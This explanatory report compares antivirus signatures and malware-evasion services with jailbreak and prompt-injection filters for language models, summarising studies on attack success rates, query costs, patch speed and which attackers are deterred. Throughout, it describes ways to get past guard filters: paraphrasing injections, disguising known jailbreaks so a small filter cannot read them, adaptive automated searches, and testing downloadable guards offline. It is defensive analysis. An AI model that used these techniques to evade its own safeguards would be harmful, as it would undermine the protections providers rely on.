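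| Family | Purpose | Different files in August | Average time between versions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Securitysuite | Fake antivirus software | 100 | 9 hours |
| Hiloti | Installing other malware | 43 | 18 hours |
| Rustock | Spam | 15 | 2.1 days |
| Gleishug | Click fraud | 15 | 3.6 days |

One of the ten used a single file all month.

The delay between a file's release and its detection is harder to establish. Part of the delay is the time a copy takes to reach the antivirus companies. Van Liebergen and colleagues found that files reached VirusTotal a median of 4.4 hours after they appeared on the devices of a large security company's customers. A malware family that changed its file every nine hours would be about halfway to its next version by then, and the companies would still have to write and distribute a signature.

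Detection rates can also be a poor guide to how well signatures alone would protect someone. Only 0.3% of new files on VirusTotal escaped every engine at first and were later flagged by several, but that figure leaves out malware that no engine ever recognised. Most people also run one antivirus product rather than VirusTotal's 70, and the engines don't rely only on signatures. *Measuring and Explaining the Effects of Android App Transformations* (2025) notes that antivirus engines are still vulnerable to altered versions of known malware, though this may be partly due to the engines' own limitations.

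### Testing malware in private

Malware authors like to check whether antivirus software will detect a file before they release it. They can do this with VirusTotal, but it shares uploaded files with antivirus companies, which can then write signatures for those files. The installation services that Caballero and colleagues infiltrated therefore told customers not to use free scanners like VirusTotal.

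Scan4You offered a private alternative from at least 2009 until 2016. It charged a fee to check files against many antivirus products and promised not to share the files with the antivirus companies. It had thousands of users, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Operator of Counter Antivirus Service “Scan4you” Sentenced to 14 Years in Prison*. One user tested malware that later stole about 40 million payment card numbers from a US retailer's customers, which cost the retailer about $292 million. The developer of Citadel, a malware kit that infected more than 11 million computers, built Scan4You's checks into the kit.

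Police arrested its operator, Ruslans Bondars, and a Russian, Jurijs Martisevs, in May 2017 (both are named in SecurityWeek's *Operator of Counter AV Service Sentenced to 14 Years in Prison*). The authorities accused Martisevs of running the service with Bondars. A US jury convicted Bondars of conspiracy and computer intrusion a year later. The court sentenced him to 14 years in September 2018 (The Hacker News, 2018) and put the losses at $20.5 billion.

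Other services kept operating. On 27 May 2025, US authorities working with the Dutch and Finnish police seized four websites, including AVCheck, which the Dutch police called one of the largest services of this kind. According to The Record's *International operation takes down crypting sites used for testing malware*, criminals had used the sites for more than a decade. The FBI linked one of them, Cryptor.biz, to the ransomware group Ryuk and to at least 37 other investigations.

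Some of the sites sold "crypting", which the U.S. Department of Justice's *Websites selling hacking tools to cybercriminals seized* defines as using software to make malware hard for antivirus programs to detect. With both crypting and a testing service, a customer could disguise a file, test it, and repeat until no scanner detected it.

The prosecutions removed convenient services and put their operators at risk, but anyone can still test malware by installing antivirus products on a spare computer and disconnecting it from the internet. None of these sources measures whether malware became easier to detect after the closures.

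### What signatures did accomplish

Signatures stop attackers from reusing the same file against many people. Once an antivirus company has recorded a malicious file, every customer's computer can block it with a quick lookup. An attacker who wants to keep infecting computers then has to keep producing new files.

Evading signatures can be expensive. According to The Record, crypting services charge from $15 to $1,000. At $15 per version, Securitysuite's 100 files would have cost $1,500 in a month. In 2010, that would have paid for roughly 8,000 to 15,000 installations on computers in the United States or Britain, at $100 to $180 per thousand.

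Automation can eliminate almost all the work of evading signatures, however. One of the installation services, Zlob, repacked its own program whenever a partner asked for a copy. Caballero and colleagues asked 27 times and received 27 different working files. Signatures are therefore a much greater burden on attackers who lack such a system.

Signatures also reduce the work left for slower methods. Some antivirus systems judge a file by its reputation, for example by the security of the computers on which it appears. Reputation is of little use for a file that has appeared only once, and rarity alone doesn't show that the file is malicious. Li, Roundy and colleagues found 80 harmless files for every malicious one among files seen on only one machine.

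Their own classifier examined features such as a file's name, its structure and the Windows functions it used. It caught 92% of the malicious files it was given, with a false-positive rate of 1.4%. If those rates held across all files, with 80 benign files for every malicious one, only about 45% of its flags would be correct. A company would therefore have good reason to settle as many cases as possible with signatures first.

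### Malware that asks a language model for new code

Language models offer another way to vary malware. In November 2025, Google described PROMPTFLUX, an experimental program designed to use Google's Gemini model to rewrite its own code so that antivirus software wouldn't recognise it. It was still in development and couldn't yet break into a victim's network. The LAMEHUG malware got its commands from a language model, so the commands didn't have to be in the file.

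A language model can change a program more thoroughly than a packer can, but it may also introduce mistakes that break the program. Malware that depends on a hosted model also needs an account or key, which the provider can disable. The text of its request to the model may stay the same from copy to copy, in which case antivirus companies could use that text as a signature.

### Are prompts like malware?

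Rewording a prompt takes even less effort than repacking a program, since any language model can produce a hundred versions in minutes. But unlike repacking, which leaves a program's behavior unchanged, rewording may stop the attack from working, so an attacker has to find a version that gets past the filter and still works.

If a fraction a of rewordings get past the filter and a fraction b of those still work on the model, each new working version takes about 1/(a·b) queries to find. In the earlier example of a thousand uses and 19 rewordings, the total without the filter was 1,400 queries. If a is 50% and b is 10%, each working rewording takes about 20 queries to find and the total rises to about 1,780. If the model is more robust and b is only 0.5%, each takes about 400 queries and the total rises to about 9,000.

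A signature filter is therefore more useful when the model behind it is already hard to fool. For malware, b is close to 100%, because the victim's processor runs whatever code the packer restores. For prompts, the value of a depends on how well filters built from observed attacks generalise, which researchers have measured separately.

Rewording can take less effort than this suggests if the attacker has a method that produces many working versions at once. For example, one run of UK AISI's automated search produced 135 attack texts.

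Antivirus software can often unpack a file and recover the original code. A filter can decode a prompt written in a simple cipher, but a prompt that has only been reworded contains no hidden original to recover. Antivirus software can also watch a program run. The nearest equivalent for a prompt is to check the model's reply, which may be harmful in the same way however the prompt is worded.

Cohen's proof does not rule out this check, because a chatbot's reply has a maximum length and the provider can always let the model finish and then inspect the result. Deciding whether the reply is harmful is still difficult, and the proof applies again when the model is an agent that can write and run programs.

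Reputation carries over only partly from files to prompts. The same malicious file may turn up on thousands of computers, but most prompts, including harmless ones, are probably unique. A provider can more easily build a reputation for an account, but attackers can buy or steal accounts.

An antivirus company has to send each new signature to its customers' machines, while the provider of a hosted model can protect all its users at once by changing one filter. But a prompt that gets past that filter may work against all of them. Cohen recommended a variety of defenses because, if everyone used the same one, a single virus might defeat them all.

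For query limits, the most important difference between antivirus products and guard models is where attackers can test them. A malware author can run antivirus products offline as often as necessary without the makers finding out. A guard model that exists only on the provider's servers can't be tested offline, so each test is a query the provider can count, record and flag. A Scan4You for prompts would have to send its customers' attempts to the provider through ordinary accounts, so it couldn't promise to keep them secret.

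This advantage disappears if anyone can download the guard model, and it shrinks if attacks transfer well from a similar model. It also depends on the provider acting on what it records, which the ban exemption in UK AISI's experiment prevented.

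## Do filters built from observed attacks stop reworded ones?

Rewording an attack prompt may get it past a signature filter, but it may also stop the prompt from working on the model. Researchers have measured how often each happens.

### Four kinds of filter

Suppose a provider has seen one jailbreak, the request for a foul-mouthed pirate's lines. The provider could build four kinds of filter from it, each broader than the one before:

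1. An exact-match filter blocks that text and nothing else. Changing one word defeats it.
2. A regular expression might block any prompt with "foul-mouthed" a few words before "pirate". It would miss a rude buccaneer.
3. A similarity filter converts prompts to embeddings and blocks those close to a stored attack. It would probably catch the buccaneer but might miss a drill sergeant.
4. A retrained guard model learns from the attack and from many generated variants of it. If the variants include sergeants and sailors, the model may learn to recognise fictional characters as a pretext for swearing.

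The broader filters are also more likely to block a novelist who wants harmless pirate dialogue.

Several open-source tools combine these methods. Rebuff and Vigil compare prompts with a database of attacks, and Vigil also applies YARA rules, like those in antivirus software. NOVA lets analysts write similar rules that combine keywords, similarity of meaning and classification by a language model. Meta's Prompt Guard and Protect AI's detector are trained guard models that anyone can download.

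### RapidResponseBench: one example per attack

Peng and colleagues built RapidResponseBench to test how far a filter can generalise from very few observed attacks. The benchmark uses six families of jailbreak. In the first, an attacking model keeps refining its prompt. The second hides the request in a table or a computer program, and the third asks the model to add a warning instead of refusing. The fourth fills the prompt with examples of harmful answers, the fifth leads up to the request over several turns, and the sixth writes the request in a cipher.

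The defender saw as little as one successful attack from each family. A language model then wrote up to 1,000 imitations per family, aimed at other harmful requests. Five defenses learned from the imitations and from harmless queries:

- A language model wrote regular expressions and revised any that matched harmless prompts.
- A simple statistical classifier learned to separate the embeddings of attacks from those of harmless prompts.
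- A guard model received the five most similar known attacks as examples whenever it judged a prompt.
- The researchers retrained the guard model itself.
- A language model wrote reminders of the target model's principles, to be added to users' prompts.

The researchers then attacked GPT-4o and two small open models with new harmful requests. Some attacks used the same techniques as the observed examples, while others used variants, such as Morse code instead of a simpler cipher.

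After one example per family, the retrained guard model cut the average attack success rate more than 240-fold on the same techniques and more than 15-fold on the variants. The regular expressions also cut it more than 15-fold on the same techniques, but they did much worse on the variants, as did the embedding classifier. Without the imitations, 12% of all attacks got past the retrained guard and succeeded, compared with about 1.3% with the full set.

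The retrained guard refused harmless queries hardly more often than before. This result probably makes the guard look slightly better than it is, because the training and test queries came from the same collection of conversations.

A 15-fold cut in the attack success rate helps more when the provider also limits attempts. Suppose half of an attacker's variants would work without the filter and about one in 30 works with it. An attacker who picks variants at random then has a 29% chance of success within 10 tries, but would almost certainly succeed without the filter.

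However, Peng and colleagues chose the variants in advance, so no attacker looked at what the updated filters blocked and wrote something different. The researchers acknowledge that attackers who know how the defense works may find ways to exploit it. In a small example from their own setup, the attack that fills the prompt with harmful examples got past the original guard model only after the researchers made a minor change aimed at that guard.

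### Templates and freshly written attacks

Filters are much better at stopping attacks that share a template. Chu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *JailbreakRadar*, tried 17 attacks on nine models, using 160 questions that the models' developers forbid. They then added eight defenses, first separately and then all together. These are the average success rates for some of the attacks:

| Attack | How it produces prompts | No added defense | Prompt Guard | All eight |
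|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIM | Copied from a public website | 62% | 0% | 0% |
| AutoDAN | Alters known jailbreaks | 70% | 0% | 0% |
| LAA | Searches for additions to a template | 87% | 0% | 0% |
| DrAttack | Substitutes harmless-looking synonyms | 63% | 57% | 36% |
| PAIR | Rewrites the prompt after each reply | 64% | 56% | 16% |
| TAP | Explores several rewrites at once | 65% | 59% | 19% |

LAA was the strongest attack when no defenses were added, but it was useless against Prompt Guard. Its prompts are all built from the same human-written text, so they resemble one another and don't look like ordinary queries. PAIR and TAP write a new, natural-sounding prompt for each question, which gives the filter much less to recognise.

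Some of the 16–36% of attacks that survived all eight defenses may have used mild questions that needed no jailbreak. The models answered 42% of the questions when asked directly. They rarely refused questions about political campaigning, for example, but usually refused those about terrorism.

Commercial chatbots show a similar weakness. *Bypassing Prompt Guards in Production with Controlled-Release Prompting* (Fairoze, Garg and colleagues, October 2025) tested 12 harmful requests on Gemini, DeepSeek, Grok and Mistral's Le Chat. All four immediately rejected well-known jailbreak texts. When the researchers disguised such texts so that a small filter couldn't read them but the main model could, the attack worked every time on the first three and 11 times out of 12 on Le Chat.

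This suggests that the filters recognised the old jailbreaks while the underlying models remained vulnerable. ChatGPT, Claude and Meta AI resisted the attack. They often began a harmful answer and then removed it, so they were probably checking replies as well as prompts.

### When the attacker responds to the filter

Nasr and colleagues tested twelve defenses against attackers who adapted to each one. Three of the defenses add protective instructions to the prompt, three train the model on known attacks, four are filters, and two run a check that is supposedly hidden from the attacker. The original evaluations reported attack success rates near zero for most of the defenses, but the adaptive attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the twelve.

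Retraining a guard model on known attacks may not protect it against adaptive ones. Meta SecAlign, a defense trained on known attacks, had a reported attack success rate of 2% for fixed prompt injections in an office simulation, but an adaptive search succeeded 96% of the time.

For the four filters, the researchers used a program that kept a pool of promising injections and asked a language model to improve them. The program saw whether the filter had flagged each attempt and how confident the filter was, and it could make up to 800 queries per scenario. These are the results with Gemini 2.5 Pro as the model behind the filter:

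| Filter | Success of a fixed attack | Success of the adaptive search | Median queries when it succeeded | User tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30% | 100% | 13 | 74% |
| Prompt Guard | 26% | 94% | 21 | 72% |
| Model Armor | 28% | 90% | 22 | 59% |
| Protect AI | 15% | 90% | 30 | 39% |
| PIGuard | 0% | 71% | 46 | 39% |

The filters made the attacker use only 8 to 33 more queries. The two filters that slowed the attacker most also did the most damage to ordinary work, cutting the number of tasks the agent completed by almost half. PIGuard stopped the fixed attack completely, so it would have looked nearly perfect in a test without an adaptive attacker.

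With GPT-5 Mini behind the filters, the search succeeded in 49–81% of scenarios, compared with 75% without a filter. The median number of queries ranged from 45 to 82 with a filter and was 58 without one. Some filters made no measurable difference for this model.

More than 500 people also attacked the defenses in a contest with $20,000 in prizes. At least one person succeeded in each of the 29 scenarios that both people and the program attempted, while the program succeeded in 69% of them. The comparison favours the people because many of them tried each scenario and the program had only one run. Of the three people who attempted all 29, the best succeeded in 75% and the other two did worse than the program.

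For each filter, the contest also included a matching challenge without it. Against Gemini 2.5 Flash, 23.8% of submissions succeeded with Prompt Guard and 9.3% without it. Prompt Guard is unlikely to have helped the attackers, so the difference probably reflects who took part or how much they had practised. Any protection it gave was too small to show up in these results.

Prompt Guard and Protect AI's detector can be downloaded, so an attacker could also run such a search in private, where no provider would count the flagged attempts.

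The filters in RapidResponseBench learned from a fixed set of attacks, while the attacks here changed against fixed filters. On a real service, both would change. The retrained guard needed only one example to respond to a new kind of attack, and the program typically needed a few dozen queries to get past a filter. A provider that quickly noticed successful attacks would therefore have a reasonable chance of keeping up with the attacker, but it would have no chance against successful attacks it never saw.

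### What a rewording costs

Biswas (2026), in *Confidently Wrong*, measured how often reworded injections got past a filter and still worked on Qwen2.5-3B, a small open model. For each of 91 injections, a language model wrote four paraphrases, and Biswas kept the one the filter rated least suspicious.

| | Prompt Guard 2 | Protect AI |
|---|---|---|
| Original injections that the filter missed | 59% | 65% |
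| Reworded injections that the filter missed | 99% | 87% |
| Reworded injections that still worked on the model | 15% | 20% |
| Reworded injections that the filter missed and that still worked | 15% | 16% |

Prompt Guard detected almost none of the injections once they were paraphrased, but paraphrasing also made them less effective. Before rewording, 38% of them had worked on the model. Rewording an instruction to get past the filter apparently made the model less likely to follow it.

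On average, this rewording left the attacker worse off than sending the original injection. In a larger set of 210 original injections, 23% got past Prompt Guard and worked on the same model, and 29% got past Protect AI's detector and worked. A sensible attacker would try the original first and reword it only if the filter blocked it. Biswas points out that a better rewriting program or more attempts would raise the success rate.

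The average combines very different results for different types of injection. Injections meant to make the model put emoji in its output always worked in their original form. After rewording, 69% of them got past Protect AI's detector and still worked, though the sample had only 13. Three other types seldom worked in their original form and never worked after rewording.

These figures give a rough value for W, the number of queries per rewording. If 15% of the chosen paraphrases succeed, the attacker needs six or seven on average. Each is chosen as the best of four, so W is about 26 queries. In the earlier example of a thousand uses and 19 rewordings, the total would rise from 1,400 queries to about 1,900.

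The filters also missed many attacks that had not been reworded. Biswas set each filter, including a smaller version of Prompt Guard, to flag 1% of harmless prompts from a standard collection. At that setting, the filters missed 1–14% of public jailbreak prompts but 69–97% of injections that hid a harmless-looking instruction in a document, such as an order to translate the answer into another language. The filters seem to react to harmful or suspicious wording, and these injections contain very little of it.

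Sending doubtful cases to a second, more expensive check wouldn't have helped here, because the filters scored the missed attacks close to zero, as safe as ordinary text.

### Catching attacks at an acceptable false-positive rate

Even without an adaptive attacker, a filter can miss most published attacks if it has to avoid blocking ordinary users. *Beyond AUROC* (Tehabsim, Al-Housani and colleagues, November 2026) tested four detectors that examine a model's internal calculations as it reads a prompt. The tests used twelve families of published jailbreaks and four older open models with 7 or 8 billion parameters.

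With a false-positive budget of 5%, the best combination of detector and model caught 74.2% of attacks, averaged over the families. With a budget of 1%, the best caught 41.6% and the worst less than 1%.

A provider also has to set the threshold on realistic traffic, because real users write in more varied ways than the people who compile test sets. When the researchers set it to give a 5% false-positive rate on curated prompts, the detectors often flagged a much larger share of prompts from real users. One detector, MTK, flagged 12–27% of them, depending on the model.

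MTK works much like a similarity filter. It compares the model's internal response to a prompt with its responses to 800 harmful and 800 harmless stored prompts. Tehabsim and colleagues tested what happens when a defender updates the store after seeing a new attack. They replaced 200 of the harmful prompts with examples of one attack family that MTK had mostly missed, then reset the threshold to keep the false-positive rate at 5%.

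On Llama 3, detection of that family rose from 0.2% to 100%, while average detection of the other eleven fell from 79% to 73%. On Mistral, the update lowered detection of the chosen family from 44% to 32% and average detection of the others from 47% to 10%. Replacing the same number with ordinary harmful prompts had a much smaller effect.

Updating a filter that generalises can make it worse at catching older attacks, unlike adding an entry to an exact-match list. A provider that patches quickly therefore still has to retest the filter on all the attacks it used to catch.

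A cruder filter, based on perplexity (how unlikely a language model rates a text's wording), caught some of the attacks that MTK missed. On three of the four models, it caught every attack in the family that MTK did so poorly on, even at a 1% budget, because those attacks end in a string of gibberish. Averaged over all twelve families, though, it caught only 9–17% of attacks.

### How long do public jailbreaks keep working?

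A filter needs fewer updates if attackers mostly reuse old material. Piet, Chow and colleagues studied this in *JailbreaksOverTime* (2025), using 3,900 jailbreak prompts and 19,650 harmless ones from February to December 2023. Most of the jailbreaks came from JailbreakChat, a website where people shared prompts and voted on them. The researchers used the votes to estimate which prompts people were likely to use each day.

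A detector trained on the first month's data missed 0.2% of jailbreaks at first and 5.5% nine months later. Retraining it every week kept the average miss rate at 0.3%, with a false-positive rate of 0.1%. Retraining on the detector's own labels was as accurate as retraining on correct ones, because new jailbreaks usually resembled older ones.

That is encouraging, but the attackers in this study weren't trying to get past the detector. The prompts also had limited variety, since about 3,000 of the 3,900 combined 76 jailbreak texts with different harmful questions. The results show that a provider can keep up with curious novices who copy prompts from a website, but they are little evidence that it can stop a skilled individual who tests new wordings against the filter.

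Self-labelling also fails when an attack looks completely new, because the detector labels it harmless and is then trained on that wrong label. Piet and colleagues therefore built a second system that looks for new signatures. When a reply seems harmful, the system separates the suspected jailbreak text from the question and tries that text with ten other harmful questions, each about a different kind of harm. If the answers contain at least five kinds of harm, the text is probably a universal jailbreak.

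This system missed 4.1% of jailbreaks that had produced harmful answers, with a false-positive rate of 1%. It was less accurate on familiar attacks than the detector retrained weekly, but it found some unfamiliar ones that the weekly detector had missed, including strings of gibberish.

How long a public jailbreak keeps working varies greatly between models. Chu and colleagues tested AIM, one of the three most popular prompts on JailbreakChat. It never worked on Llama 3, but it worked on 62% of questions with GPT-4 and all of them with DeepSeek-V3, the newest model in the study. A published jailbreak can therefore remain useful for a long time if a developer does nothing about it.

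Filters can shorten that lifetime because they are much easier to update than the model. According to Piet and colleagues, a model's safety training is often months or more behind the latest jailbreaks. A provider can retrain a small filter every week, or sooner if it learns of a serious attack.

The provider first has to find out about the attack. Peng and colleagues suggest bug bounties, which pay people to report weaknesses. These work best if the people reporting jailbreaks use methods similar to those of malicious attackers and find the jailbreaks first. Bounties can take a lot of effort, as the contest to break Anthropic's classifiers showed. Peng and colleagues also note that people have publicly broken leading defenses within hours of their release.

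### When is a one-day patch fast enough?

Suppose an attacker takes W hours to find a working prompt, uses it until the provider blocks it D hours later, and then starts looking for another. The attacker has a working prompt for a share

D/(D + W)

of the time. The delay D includes the time the provider takes to notice the attack as well as the time it takes to update the filter.

A rate limit increases W. At 20 queries an hour from one account, 26 queries take 1.3 hours and 400 queries take 20 hours. The attacker then has a working prompt for these shares of the time:

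| Time until the filter blocks the attack | 26 queries per rewording | 400 queries per rewording |
|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 43% | 5% |
| 1 day | 95% | 55% |
| 1 week | 99% | 89% |

A fast patch and a strict rate limit therefore make each other more effective, particularly when rewordings are hard to find. A patch that takes a day does little to slow an attacker who needs only 26 queries to find the next version. An attacker who has prepared several versions in advance, for example with UK AISI's method, can switch immediately unless the updated filter recognises those too.

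Whether a day's delay matters also depends on how quickly the harm builds up. If a fraudster wants a model to write 1,000 scam messages a day for a month, a patch after one day prevents 97% of them, provided the fraudster doesn't find another jailbreak. The same is true of a project that needs the model's help over many weeks. Peng and colleagues add that attackers may first try a jailbreak on something minor, such as getting the model to swear, which gives the provider a chance to block it before the attackers try anything worse.

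If one answer, such as a crucial step in making a weapon, is enough to cause serious harm, a patch after the first success comes too late. The patch can still stop others from using the same jailbreak, but the provider can't take back what the first attacker learned. Peng and colleagues accept that rapid patching may be inadequate on its own in such cases.

How well a filter limits prompt injection depends on how fast the attack spreads. If an attacker emails the same injection to 1,000 companies over a month, a filter that blocks it after a day protects nearly all of them, but it may protect none if the attacker sends every email in the first hour.

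## Which attackers does a higher cost deter?

A $3,000 search deters somebody who only wants to see a chatbot swear. A fraud gang that makes $500 from each victim recovers the money after six victims, and an intelligence service can easily afford the search.

The gang also has to recover the cost of failed searches. If a search has only a one-in-four chance of producing a working attack, each working attack has to bring in 24 victims for the gang to break even on average. A filter that usually blocked the attack after ten victims would make the business unprofitable, even though the gang could afford the search.

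### A model of who gives up

A safety case is a structured argument that a system is safe enough to release. Clymer and colleagues built an example around how much effort attackers are willing to make. A paid red team tries to get answers to a set of harmful requests. For each member, the developer plots the number of requests fulfilled against the hours spent, adding the time the member would have lost to bans. The developer can separately test how much fixing weaknesses quickly slows attackers. Experts then estimate how long people who want to cause harm would keep trying.

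Suppose a project needs r harmful requests, and somebody with an unprotected model would make Q of them a day. If getting around the safeguards for all r requests takes E(r) days, then

p_post(r/Q + E(r)) = p_pre(r/Q),

where p_pre(t) and p_post(t) are the chances of success after t days of work without and with the safeguards. The attacker reaches the same chance of success as before, but later. The expected harm per year is

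a · D · ∫ p(t) f(t) dt,

where a is the number of attempts per year, D is the average damage from a success, and f(t) describes how the time people will invest is distributed. The model then subtracts the harm expected without any AI assistant, since some attempts would succeed anyway.

In an example with invented numbers, a project needs 60 harmful requests at three a day, so it takes four working weeks. If the provider blocks each jailbreak after one day of use, the attacker needs 20 jailbreaks. Finding each one and replacing any banned accounts takes a day and a half, which adds six weeks. The project then takes ten weeks, compared with sixteen without AI.

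| Attackers | Would work for 4 weeks | Would work for 10 weeks | Would work for 16 weeks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 novices | 60 | 12 | 5 |
| 5 funded groups | 5 | 5 | 5 |

Five novices finish without AI, 60 finish with an unprotected assistant, and 12 finish with a protected one. The safeguards therefore deter 48 of the 55 additional novices who would finish with an unprotected assistant. They deter none of the funded groups, which still finish six weeks sooner than without AI.

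Most of the delay comes from blocking. If the provider never blocked a jailbreak, the first one would work for the whole project, the delay would shrink to a day and a half, and nearly all 60 novices would continue.

The result also depends heavily on how patient novices are, which is hard to find out. If 30 of them, rather than 12, would work for ten weeks, the safeguards would deter only 30 of the 55. Clymer and colleagues call their calculation a toy model with very uncertain inputs. Their safety case starts from the claim that the assistant adds serious risk only by helping novices, so a developer can't use it to show that funded groups pose no danger.

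### How long does it take to find a jailbreak?

Anthropic invited 405 people to attack a prototype of its Constitutional Classifiers, with rewards of up to $15,000. Nobody got answers to all ten harmful questions with even half the detail of an unprotected model's answers. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong et al., 2025) estimates the total effort at 4,720 hours (90% confidence interval 3,242 to 7,417). People spent about 3,700 hours in a separate contest that produced one universal jailbreak.

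A total like 4,720 hours can make a defense look harder to break than it is. The 405 people in the test averaged less than 12 hours each, so their results are weak evidence of what one determined person could do in six months.

In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) compared four later versions. They classified an attack as a high-risk vulnerability if it got detailed answers to more than five of eight questions, and as universal if it worked on all eight.

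| Version | Attackers' queries | High-risk vulnerabilities | Universal jailbreaks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers | 695,000 | 13 | 4 |
| One classifier that reads both together | 226,000 | 2 | 1 |
| Cheap classifier first, better one if needed | 569,000 | 5 | 0 |
| Production version | 198,000 | 1 | 0 |

The four universal jailbreaks against the first version took an average of 27 hours to find, and the one against the second took 100 hours. Attackers spent a total of about 1,736 hours on the production version, but the person who found its one high-risk vulnerability needed only 30. A provider that wants to know how soon the best attackers will succeed should pay more attention to the 30 hours than to the total, because one finder can pass the attack on to everyone else.

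It is unclear how much safer the production version is. At the third version's rate, 198,000 queries would have revealed at most one vulnerability about half the time. Even at the first version's rate, that would have happened about 12% of the time. Experts outside the reward program also found universal jailbreaks against the third version, although they needed automated tools and a lot of effort.

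Government specialists have usually needed only hours to jailbreak a system. The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* (late 2025) states that its testers found universal jailbreaks in every system they examined. For biological misuse, an expert needed 10 minutes to jailbreak one system, using a publicly known weakness. Another system, released six months later, took more than seven hours and required a new attack. The institute expected a novice to need far longer. It also found that robustness depended mainly on how much effort the developer put into safeguards, and hardly at all on how capable the model was.

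In 2026 the institute took six hours to develop a universal jailbreak for harmful cybersecurity requests to GPT-5.5, according to The Decoder. OpenAI then updated its safeguards, but the institute couldn't verify the final version. The institute also found universal cyber jailbreaks in every round of testing before the launch of GPT-5.6, some within hours, according to the security company Penligent's summary of OpenAI's system card. OpenAI blocked those attacks before the release.

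At an assumed $200 an hour, seven hours of expert work would cost $1,400. Clymer and colleagues assume that a novice has less than $30,000. A novice near that limit could easily pay $1,400 but would have to find an expert willing to help.

### Searching without an expert

*AI Security Leaderboard* (Timm, Struppek et al., 2026) estimated the cost of a search for jailbreaks that takes very little skill. The researchers, most of them at the non-profit FAR.AI, collected 67 building blocks for jailbreaks, such as false authority or text encodings. Software combined them at random into 1,000 attacks, and an experienced red-teamer put together another 500. An attack counted as universal if it worked on at least 75% of the harmful requests in one of five fields, such as chemical weapons or hacking.

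| Model | Universal, of 1,000 random attacks | Universal, of 500 expert attacks | Average cost of finding one at random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 | $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 | $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | Over $14,000, if one exists |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | Over $14,000, if one exists |

Against Grok 4.5, 6% of the random attacks were universal, compared with 77% of the expert's. The $58 therefore buys a universal attack that an expert would probably find on the first or second try. That figure applies only to an attacker who already has FAR.AI's software. The organisation's announcement, *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), warns that these figures measure difficulty and are not market prices.

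The $14,000 is a statistical lower limit for this one kind of search. The test excluded attacks that adapt to the model's replies, and before GPT-5.6's launch, UK AISI's experts had broken it within hours. A skilled attacker might therefore need much less than $14,000.

Attackers whom Claude refuses will probably try Grok next, so the cost that matters is that of breaking the cheapest model good enough for the job. Making Fable ten times harder to break would deter attackers who need something only Fable can do, at least until a less protected model catches up, but not those who can get the same help from Grok for $58. The UK AI Security Institute argues that even a temporary lead is useful because it gives society time to prepare.

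### Is a jailbroken answer worth the price?

Some jailbreaks make the model's answers worse. Cunningham and colleagues tried two attacks that scatter a request across a longer text and disguise the reply. On a graduate-level science test, Claude Opus 4 scored 74% normally, 49% with one attack and 32% with the other.

Stronger models lose much less performance than weaker ones when jailbroken. In the May 2026 tests by Zhu and colleagues, jailbreaks reduced Claude Haiku 4.5's benchmark performance by an average of 33%, while the same jailbreaks reduced Opus 4.6's by less than 8%. Haiku often failed to decode requests written in a complicated cipher, while the larger models could read them and still answer the question.

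The loss also depends on the task. Across the models, it averaged 12% on a test that mostly requires recalling biology facts and 22% on the graduate-level science test, which requires more reasoning. In a preliminary experiment with a version of Opus 4.6 working as an agent, a selection of the jailbreaks reduced performance by 40%.

The main tests may understate the loss because they were multiple-choice, so a model could get some answers right by guessing. The researchers also counted only the best of ten ways of asking for each jailbreak, and a real attacker would first have to find it.

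Even a small loss of accuracy can make a long project much less likely to succeed. Suppose a model gets each step right 90% of the time, and a jailbreak lowers that to 83%. The chance of getting all ten steps of a project right falls from 35% to 16%. An expert can spot a mistake and ask again, but Sharma and colleagues point out that non-experts usually can't check scientific answers. The loss therefore hurts novices most, who are also the people delays are most likely to deter. Zhu and colleagues nevertheless advise developers not to rely on this loss in safety cases, because it is shrinking as models improve.

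### Discounting success by the queries spent

An attack success rate gives the same credit to an attack that works on the first query as to one that works on the 250th. In October 2026, Menon and Cheng (2026), in *Beyond Attack Success Rate*, proposed reducing the credit for later successes, because each extra query gives the provider another chance to notice the attack. They score each harmful request as

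max{0, S − c·(K/N)²},

where S is 1 for a success and 0 for a failure, K is the number of queries after the first, N is the largest number allowed, and c sets the size of the penalty. With c at 0.2, as in their tests, a success on the last query still earns 0.8.

Three attacks were tested on small open models. Against one of these models, Zephyr, PAIR scored 48% instead of 60%, and GCG, the suffix search by Zou and colleagues, scored 45% instead of 53%. The third attack, which used a single query, still scored 61%.

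The idea is sensible, but the formula measures queries only as a share of each attack's own allowance. PAIR always used its full 20 queries, so it lost a fifth of its score, the largest possible penalty, on all three models. GCG was allowed 250 steps and lost only 15–16%. An attacker would also have to run GCG on a private copy of a model, where no provider would see those steps.

*Risk Under Pressure* (Ehghaghi, Ecsedi et al., 2026) instead measures an attacker's effort in computing operations, so very different attacks can be compared. But computing may be a small part of the cost if the attacker keeps losing accounts. For attacks on a hosted model, the number of flags per success would be more useful, because a provider could convert it into accounts and then into money. None of these measures includes what the attacker gains, so a defender has to estimate that separately.

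### One finder, many users

Novices don't need to find a jailbreak themselves if somebody sells or publishes one. A universal jailbreak is particularly easy to share because whoever gets it only has to insert a new question.

Suppose finding a jailbreak costs $30,000 and the finder can sell it to 50 people a day. If it works for a month, 1,500 buyers can split the cost at $20 each. If the provider blocks it after a day, 50 buyers have to pay $600 each. If it lasts only an hour, about two buyers have to pay $15,000 each. Fast blocking doesn't change the cost of the search, but it makes the jailbreak too expensive for most novices.

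A seller might prefer a few wealthy customers, since every new buyer makes the provider more likely to notice the attack. The provider can also pose as a customer. In Clymer and colleagues' example, the developer buys jailbreaks on the black market whenever the price falls to what a novice might pay. One purchase could let the developer block the jailbreak for every buyer, but the payment also rewards the seller and may encourage people to search for more jailbreaks.

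Some people publish jailbreaks for free, as a hobby or for recognition, so novices can use them without having to search for their own. Timm and colleagues mostly adapted the ideas behind public prompts, because they expected exact copies to work less well since providers block them. According to FAR.AI's announcement, anyone could find the building blocks of some successful attacks online in about 15 minutes.

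### When an AI agent does the searching

Clymer and colleagues measure the difficulty of a jailbreak mainly by how much of the attacker's own time it takes. This measure is misleading if an AI agent can do the work. A novice who would never spend six weeks looking for jailbreaks might be willing to leave a program running that long. In the invented example, more than 12 of the 100 novices might then finish the project.

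An agent also provides some of the skill that novices lack, and stronger attacking models succeed more often with the same number of queries. A developer that bases its safety case on human red-teamers working by hand may therefore overestimate how many novices will give up.

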